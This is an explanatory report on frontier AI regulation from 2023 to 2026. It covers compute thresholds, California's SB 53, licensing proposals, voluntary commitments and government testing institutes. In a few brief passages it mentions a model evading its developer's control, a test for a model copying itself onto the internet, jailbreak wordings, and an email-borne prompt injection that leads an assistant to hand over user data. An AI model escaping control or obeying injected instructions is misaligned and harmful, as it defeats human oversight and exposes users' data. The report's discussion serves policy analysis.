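# What governments or an independent body could require of frontier AI developers: proposals, laws and lobbying from 2023 to December 2026

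## What regulators can ask of an AI developer, and who could do the asking

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws, bills and voluntary arrangements covering the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers and many legislators call these models frontier models and the companies that train them frontier developers. Related terms include the "dual-use foundation models" of a 2023 White House order and the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law and AI, warns that the three terms are not synonyms.

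California's SB 53, a 2025 statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), illustrates the scale of the dangers at issue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

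By December 2026 the EU had binding rules for frontier developers and several American states had their own. Congress had bills but no statute.

### Which companies the rules are for

Very few organizations develop frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* attributes the most powerful systems to a handful of companies and laboratories. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

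*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. This definition is close to what people worry about, but it is an awkward trigger for legal duties because a company cannot know before training where its model will rank. Legislators therefore use proxies, which Brundage and colleagues accept are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

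The most common proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American laws and bills usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets it at 10^25. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take roughly 10,000 such chips a year. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, written while the bill was pending, experts estimate that a training run of this size costs in the high tens of millions of dollars.

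Compute is a useful basis for a regulatory threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that a high threshold automatically spares smaller competitors. But Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, because they thought it too crude to determine which safeguards a model needs.

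The 10^26 threshold has also become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics while almost certainly falling under the threshold. Its strength came from further training after the main run and from the computing it used while working on an answer. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main run, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training made up 10 to 20% of the total. SB 53 counts this later training too, but not the computing a model uses to answer questions. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, and Epoch AI warns that regulators will either face a large number of them or have to keep raising it.

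Sources disagree even on how many models exceed California's threshold. Brookings says that no current model does. *SB 53 FAQs* had already named OpenAI and xAI as having crossed it, and Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, counts a handful of models over it. The Brookings claim looks like a mistake, but an easy one to make, because developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model.

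Rules can instead apply to a company based on its revenue or spending. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test alone would miss a laboratory that had raised billions but sold nothing, which is one reason to consider spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that annual spending on AI research or compute could trigger the rules. They argue that some of the risk depends on how a company guards its secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders, regardless of the model it is training. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, combines compute, revenue and spending tests.

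### What a rule can demand

The lightest requirement is to publish a safety framework, a written plan setting out which dangers the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. SB 53 requires one from every large frontier developer, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its plan. But each company writes its own plan, and the campaign group ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. That is a fair description of SB 53, since a company with a weak framework can comply by following it.

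Regulators can require developers to report incidents they might prefer to keep quiet. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. What a developer must report depends on how the law defines an incident. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts in California only if someone dies or is hurt, while the theft alone would count under the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

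The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 bar developers from silencing or retaliating against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

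After that, outsiders either evaluate or audit. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using information the public cannot see. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, an evaluation would reveal it. An audit would check whether the company ran the test before release, as it had promised in its framework, whether anyone with the power to delay the release saw the result, and whether the protections the company described were in place. A company could pass its audit even if its model did badly in an evaluation, or fail even if its model did well.

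The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with EU law, requires signatories to give independent evaluators access, at least where they can find qualified ones. California requires large developers only to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Illinois will require an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, according to Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Auditors need something definite to check, and Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims were often too vague to audit.

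Under pre-release review, the government tests models itself. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update reports in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

An emergency order stops or restricts a particular model. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The federal government has already improvised something similar. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic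 disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted the controls after informal negotiations.

Under a licensing rule, a company needs permission before it can sell a model, rather than being free to sell it until an emergency order arrives. The licence can cover a model or a firm. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each advanced model's release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter would instead license the firm. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a permit to operate at all, modelled on the supervision of national banks and up for renewal every ten years. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already suggested licensing the release of frontier models and potentially their development.

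The strictest option is for the state to order developers to stop. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bans on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, among the ideas with some bipartisan support. It also mentions William Lawrence, a newly elected member of Congress from Michigan, who called for a pause on AI development.

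### Liability, the alternative after the fact

Liability leaves the developer free to choose its own precautions and makes it pay if harm follows from poor ones. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that the attorney general could have sought damages if a breach of that duty caused harm.

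Under liability, no official has to work out the right safeguard in advance. But liability works least well for the harms at issue here, because a large enough disaster could cost more than the company is worth, and money does not undo deaths. Courts would also have to decide what reasonable care means in a field with few settled practices. *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises one answer, proposed by Dean Ball, in which private bodies licensed by government would set standards as part of a scheme for handling civil liability when customers misuse a model. Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to leave evidence of care that a company could show in court.

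### Who could enforce the rules

Congress could have an existing agency regulate AI developers. It did something similar in 1976, when it gave the Food and Drug Administration, which already regulated medicines, the power to approve high-risk medical devices before sale. This is quick, but the agency may be poorly suited to the work. Thomas notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a candidate in one Treasury-backed plan, lacks both the technical expertise and the security-clearance arrangements to test a model for cyber or biological threats.

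A new agency can hire staff specifically to regulate AI developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a specialized agency that Congress created in 1974, licenses civilian reactors and inspects them while they run. Thomas thinks a new agency is the hardest option to legislate and could take years to set up. He adds that independence from the White House matters less now that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

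Governments have so far relied on testing institutes that have no power to compel developers. The precedent from other industries is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that CAISI has substantially less. Neither institute can block the release of a model it finds to have a dangerous capability.

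Private verifiers add staff that governments struggle to hire. The precedent is accounting, where private firms audit listed American companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers those firms, inspects their work and can discipline them. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar system for AI, with the Commerce Department licensing "independent verification organizations." According to Rep. Trahan's office in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, and only the Secretary could then issue an emergency order. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of rubber-stamping if developers choose and pay their verifiers.

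An industry self-regulatory body goes further and lets companies help write the rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the SEC supervises, writes and enforces binding rules for American securities brokers. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Thomas, who is not neutral because he proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, argues that such a body could pay engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress will not let a civil service do. He also wants the supervising agency to be able to impose its own rule when the industry body fails to produce an adequate one. The electricity industry shows the need for this power. The federal energy regulator can order the industry's self-regulatory body to propose a standard on a given matter, but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate.

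The last candidate is an international body. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites to check governments' declarations about their nuclear material. AI has no equivalent agency. A network of government institutes, founded in 2024, runs joint testing exercises, but its members cannot inspect one another's companies.

### Bills, preemption and lobbying

Several of the American proposals above are not yet bills. Jayapal's charter is an outline, and the SAFE AI Act, another House proposal, is a discussion draft, a text that its sponsors circulate for comment. A proposal becomes a bill when a member of Congress introduces it, and it then goes to one or more committees. LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows both steps on July 23, 2026. Committees can amend a bill, approve it or take no action on it. To become law, it must then pass the House and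 the Senate in identical wording, and either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Unfinished bills lapse when the two-year Congress ends, next in early January 2027.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the November elections the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This matters for the bills now under consideration, because the Democrats will have a majority in both chambers but will be four votes short of being able to end a Senate debate alone and well short of being able to override a veto by President Trump.

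A federal statute can also displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. States may demand more than a federal law requires if Congress sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling. If a federal law required an audit every two years, for example, Illinois could keep its yearly audit under a floor but would lose it under a ceiling. SB 53 overrides local rules on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025, and does not apply where federal law preempts it.

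Lobbying here means any organised attempt to influence what lawmakers or officials do about AI. The legal category is narrower and centres on paid lobbyists. The broader sense includes companies, campaign groups, and current and former employees. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed mandatory outside reviews. The campaign group ARI has published its own blueprint for federal law. A former Meta employee and a co-founder of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice spoke at a hearing on surveillance AI that Jayapal hosted in September 2026.

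## 2023: proposals for a licence and a new agency

The first prominent American proposals for regulating frontier AI were among the strictest, and Congress enacted none of them. In 2023 the chief executive of OpenAI, two senators and a large group of researchers all suggested licensing the release of the most powerful models, and perhaps their training.

A licence was an obvious place to start because governments already license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks. Senators also felt that they had acted too late on social media. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of a Senate hearing that May, Richard Blumenthal says that Congress failed to meet the moment then and must act on AI before the risks become real. A licence was also less drastic than some other proposals. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop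 training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It probably also helped that OpenAI had future models in mind when it asked for a licence, so its request threatened no product then on sale.

### What OpenAI asked for

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. In his opening statement he suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above a capability threshold. Under questioning he was more definite, calling for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences, according to Brookings. He told Senator John Kennedy that a model should also have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and that independent experts should audit compliance.

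The law firm Pillsbury lists the Democratic senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among supporters of a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules of either kind.

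Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency) for the most advanced projects. This agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. They expected to reach it in stages, with companies first adopting some of the requirements voluntarily and individual countries then imposing them. They also suggested a joint project run by major governments, or an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year.

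The body OpenAI described would have more power than the IAEA. The IAEA does not license reactors, and when its inspectors find a breach, it reports to the United Nations Security Council, whose members decide what to do. OpenAI wanted an authority that could itself limit a product's release, which is closer to a national nuclear regulator with worldwide jurisdiction. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. OpenAI proposed tracking computing power and electricity, which could reveal a large training run but would help little once a finished model had leaked.

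Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute objected in 2023 that the IAEA model had already failed. North Korea supports his objection, since it expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors could warn other governments but could not make them act.

OpenAI's proposal exempted models below a high threshold. Altman and his co-founders wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build such models without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies, so in effect OpenAI's own products at the time would not have needed a licence.

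### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a less accommodating outline for a law in September 2023, which covered existing products. AGORA's text of the outline, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), gives GPT-4 as an example of a general-purpose model whose developer would have to register with an independent oversight body. It also covers models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.

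Besides licensing, the senators wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm. They also wanted Congress to state that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. Their plan would give independent researchers access to the data they need to evaluate models.

The framework is about a page long. It lists the programmes a company must run but omits the hardest part, which is what test result would make the company lose its licence. Blumenthal told a reporter that he hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023). AGORA's copy dates from September 2024, when the framework was still a proposal.

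Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham had proposed a different kind of licence that July. Their bill would have licensed "dominant" platforms, defined by numbers of users and annual sales, and required top executives to certify compliance every year. A test based on size can miss a newcomer. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that OpenAI was relatively obscure until it released ChatGPT.

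### The research case, and how far it went

Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors made the fullest case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, others at universities and policy institutes, and they did not necessarily all agree with every claim in the paper. They argued that frontier models pose three problems that together distinguish them from most other software.

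"Frontier AI Regulation", a paper published in July 2023, called one obstacle to regulation the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly, and nobody can test for every possible skill. Users find more after release by retraining the model on specialised data, connecting it to other software, or asking it to reason step by step, which was found to improve its answers. A regulator who examines a model once, before release, may therefore see a weaker system than the one people end up using.

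The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users find wordings that get round the refusal. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant that reads it hands over the user's data. Many of a model's skills are useful for both good and bad purposes, and the developer often cannot tell which purpose a user has.

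Finally, models spread, which the paper called the proliferation problem. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers that February, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Even when a company kept its weights secret, competitors commonly matched or beat its results within a year or two.

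If Anderljung and his co-authors were right, IBM's approach of regulating uses would leave a gap, because a criminal with a leaked model does not work in a regulated sector. They wanted rules that applied during development, at release and afterwards, and proposed three building blocks:

- a process for setting safety standards, which would include tests for dangerous capabilities, outside scrutiny and repeated checks after release
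- ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, such as mandatory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers
- a way to make companies comply, which could mean voluntary certification, a regulator with the power to fine, or a licence.

"Frontier AI Regulation" described licensing as warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It cautioned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could be excessive. A licence for release alone might come too late, it argued, because a thief could steal a model beforehand and the developer might already be using it internally. A separate licence for development could require good security and a risk assessment before each training run. The paper cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test flights.

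The paper called for standards and reporting immediately, and treated licensing as something governments might need later. It therefore offers less support for a licence in 2023 than its place in the debate might suggest.

### The objections and the replies

Guha and colleagues asked whether government could carry out disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and whether each would reduce the harm it was meant to address. They found problems with all four. Disclosure rules may demand information that companies cannot collect, registration may miss the dangerous models, and audits are effective but expensive. Guha and colleagues expected licensing to do more unintended harm than disclosure or registration, because an agency that gets its criteria wrong keeps useful products off the market.

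The most common question about licensing was who would benefit. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, argued that big companies can afford to deal with a licensing bureaucracy and can influence its requirements to keep newer competitors out. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission repeated this warning in 2026. Guha and colleagues pointed to the drug industry, where one study estimated the median cost of bringing a new treatment to market at $1.141 billion.

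According to GeekWire (2023), Altman replied that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train such models, including his own. This protects a start-up only while it stays small. To compete with OpenAI, it would have to cross the threshold and meet conditions that OpenAI may have helped to write. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for the paperwork, but a long wait for approval would hurt it more, since an established competitor would have other products to sell in the meantime. Anderljung and his co-authors proposed subsidies to help smaller developers comply, and accepted that regulation could still strengthen incumbents. The objection is strongest against a slow process with conditions drafted by industry, and Congress could have designed a better process.

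A harder problem was that nobody could yet say what a safe model was. Car regulators design crash tests to resemble real crashes, but Guha and colleagues noted that a general-purpose model has no particular task for a test to imitate. Developers also update models often, so the agency would have to decide which changes required a new licence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, found similar difficulties in copying the approval system of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The product is hard to define, and some of the risks are too uncertain to assign a probability.

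Anderljung and his co-authors had tried to avoid this problem by sorting models according to the worst harm they could cause. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions would need no special restrictions. One that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released. But an agency would spend most of its time on models between these extremes. Their example was an assistant that helps to create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape those vaccines. They acknowledged that no robust set of tests existed. The critics were right about this in 2023, because an agency would have had to approve or refuse models using tests that few people trusted.

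Researchers also disagreed about whether the models were dangerous at all. In an hour-long exercise at MIT, students without scientific training used chatbots to get the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and of DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues replied that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, and that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good. Anderljung and his co-authors accepted that a capability counts as dangerous only if it makes harm significantly easier than it already was. The Wikipedia comparison was a fair answer to claims about the chatbots of 2023, but it cannot show whether later models are dangerous.

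Licensing was especially threatening to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Much of what outsiders know about large models comes from studying open ones, according to Guha and colleagues, and fewer people would look for flaws if a licence restricted access. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that open release can be an important public good. They wanted developers to hold back only potentially dangerous models until they could show that release was safe, because no one can recall a model after people have downloaded it. They suggested exempting models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But someone could train an exempt open model further until it passed that threshold, so they also considered some minimal rules for open models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of that amount, which gave open-source developers reason to doubt that the exemption would hold.

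Licensing would also require an agency able to review the models. Guha and colleagues noted that the FDA had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, so in a sense the United States already had an AI licensing agency. But those devices have narrow purposes, and the FDA's review process would be slow for frontier models. Its median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, and it may have achieved even that speed partly by accepting less evidence. A new agency would also have to compete with AI companies for engineers. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework called for strict conflict-of-interest rules, which would guard against officials favouring a former or future employer but might also shrink the pool of recruits.

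Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* cites the months or years needed to set up an agency as an objection to licensing. Anderljung and his co-authors saw the delay as a reason to start early, before governments were certain of the best approach.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, rejected licensing in June 2023. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argued that governments could not enforce a licence and that trying to stop advanced AI from spreading would benefit only the incumbents. These claims are in tension, since a licence that nobody can enforce should not keep anyone out of the market. They could both be partly true if law-abiding start-ups gave up while developers abroad carried on. Guha and colleagues also expected developers overseas to evade the rules.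 Anderljung and his co-authors suggested applying the rules to any model offered to people in a country, wherever its developer was based. This would work on a foreign company that wants American customers, but not on one that posts its weights online for free.

The courts looked like a smaller obstacle. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may protect some model algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. The government would still have to follow administrative law and, to satisfy due process, define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.

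### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required the reporting that Anderljung and his co-authors had wanted but did not require a licence. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence, so he did not need a vote in Congress.

The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a sufficiently large model. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the work from attack, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The threshold was 10^26 operations, which Anderljung and his co-authors had used as an example in July. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was a thousand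 times lower.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of each cluster. The order set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so the government could learn who planned to train a covered model and also where someone might train one.

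Biden's order gave the government a right to information it had never been entitled to before, but no power to stop a release. A company that reported an alarming test result did not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. The order placed little burden on companies, since no publicly known model had reached the threshold when Biden signed it.

A president could revoke the order at any time. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 that day.

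### Why licensing left the mainstream agenda

By then licensing had lost most of its momentum. Its supporters had not worked out what a developer would have to prove, and even sympathetic researchers thought the tests were not ready. Reporting and audits could begin before those problems were solved. They would also produce some of the evidence a licensing agency would need, so a legislator who wanted licences in the long run had good reason to start with these weaker requirements. Blumenthal and Hawley themselves moved on to their bill for an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy.

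The companies' message changed too. When Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, the hearing was about how to beat China. Fortune (2025) reports that he warned largely friendly senators against ill-considered rules that would leave American AI "slowed down". Licensing is the type of rule most open to that complaint, because it makes a company wait even when its model turns out to be harmless.

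The Trump administration ruled out licensing in a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators. The Hoover Institution notes that the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Supporters in Congress nonetheless revived the idea that year, in Schiff's bill to require approval of each model and Jayapal's outline for a federal charter.

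## 2023 to 2026: voluntary commitments and government testing institutes

While senators discussed licences in 2023, the White House asked AI companies to make voluntary commitments. Seven companies agreed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The first seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

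Governments could obtain voluntary commitments quickly because nobody had to pass a law or set up an agency. The commitments also let companies try out practices that regulators did not yet understand well enough to require. The companies said they would keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments outlasted Executive Order 14110, and the Trump White House returned to the voluntary approach in its September 2026 accord.

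### What the companies promised

The White House list had eight commitments. Companies would:

- red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, including from their own employees
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
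- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models, so it did not cover the products people were using at the time. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best, which made more sense for signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce that were not at the frontier.

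Outsiders can check some of these promises. They can see whether a company has a reward scheme for reporting flaws, and they can read what it publishes about a new model. Other promises were too vague to check. Wang and colleagues asked what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy or on protecting children, which the White House text did not define. The promise to secure model weights included specific measures, such as limiting which employees can reach the weights, but it is hard to check because a company that publishes the details of its security may help a thief.

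Sixteen companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea. They included Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and explain how the company had chosen them and what it would do if a model reached one. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

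The 2023 list had contained no such promise to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them. It could also change its approach, provided it published its reasons. An outsider could check whether a framework existed by the deadline and contained thresholds. Checking the promise to stop was much harder, because it took effect only once the company itself had concluded that its model was too dangerous.

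### How well they kept their word

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 signatories, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was about 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

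Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors, so the one-point difference between OpenAI and Anthropic means little. Larger gaps are more informative, such as the one between the seven companies that signed first, which averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later, which averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores may reflect what companies would have done anyway.

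Companies did best on the promises that were easiest to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to promote the models. They averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, so they had nothing to mark. The eight that did averaged 84%. The average on rewards for reporting flaws was 34%.

Companies scored worst on weight security, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none earned full marks.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the American testing institute access to their models.

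A zero in this study may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing about what it did. Only the sixth commitment required public reporting, so a company could keep most of its promises in private and still score badly. Some points were also generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct undermined it. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

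MIT Technology Review asked the companies directly in 2024, and six of the first seven signatories replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information or reporting to the public. This broadly matches the later scores, although the magazine relied on what companies chose to tell a journalist.

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judged the quality of companies' safety work as well as whether they had published something. Staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, organised it under 37 indicators, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, and each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to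 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Signed at Seoul | Published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | No |

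Z.ai and Mistral were therefore more than a year late on the Seoul promise that was easiest to check, which was to publish a framework. The table also shows that publishing a framework guaranteed little, since xAI published one and still failed. The reviewers complained that xAI had no procedure for deciding about a model's release once it crossed a threshold.

According to the institute, none of the nine companies, including the leading ones, had run trials on its current flagship model to measure how much it would help a person do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI said in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It had promised in 2023 to share information about risks with governments, but the promise did not require it to write down when it would do so.

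The grades warrant some caution. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI development, and two of its indicators reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence. Four companies received lower grades than in the previous edition, but the institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military work, which could have lowered a company's grade even if its conduct had not changed. The ranking is more persuasive than the trend, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top three places in both studies even though the methods differed.

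Neither study could examine what happens inside a company. The institute says it had to assume official reports were truthful, and that it could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Its entries on whether companies had put their frameworks into practice came partly from the companies' own survey answers. Anthropic, for example, described its framework as substantially implemented, and no outsider could confirm this from public documents.

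### The testing institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models under agreements with the developers. They can see some information that the public cannot, but the developers decide what to hand over.

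Government testers can get much more access than customers do. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with UK AISI on the safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, mainly to prevent biological misuse. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI said it had supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety-monitoring models. Anthropic said it had given American and British government researchers access to its Claude models at different stages of development, and to the classifier it uses to detect attempts to get round its safeguards.

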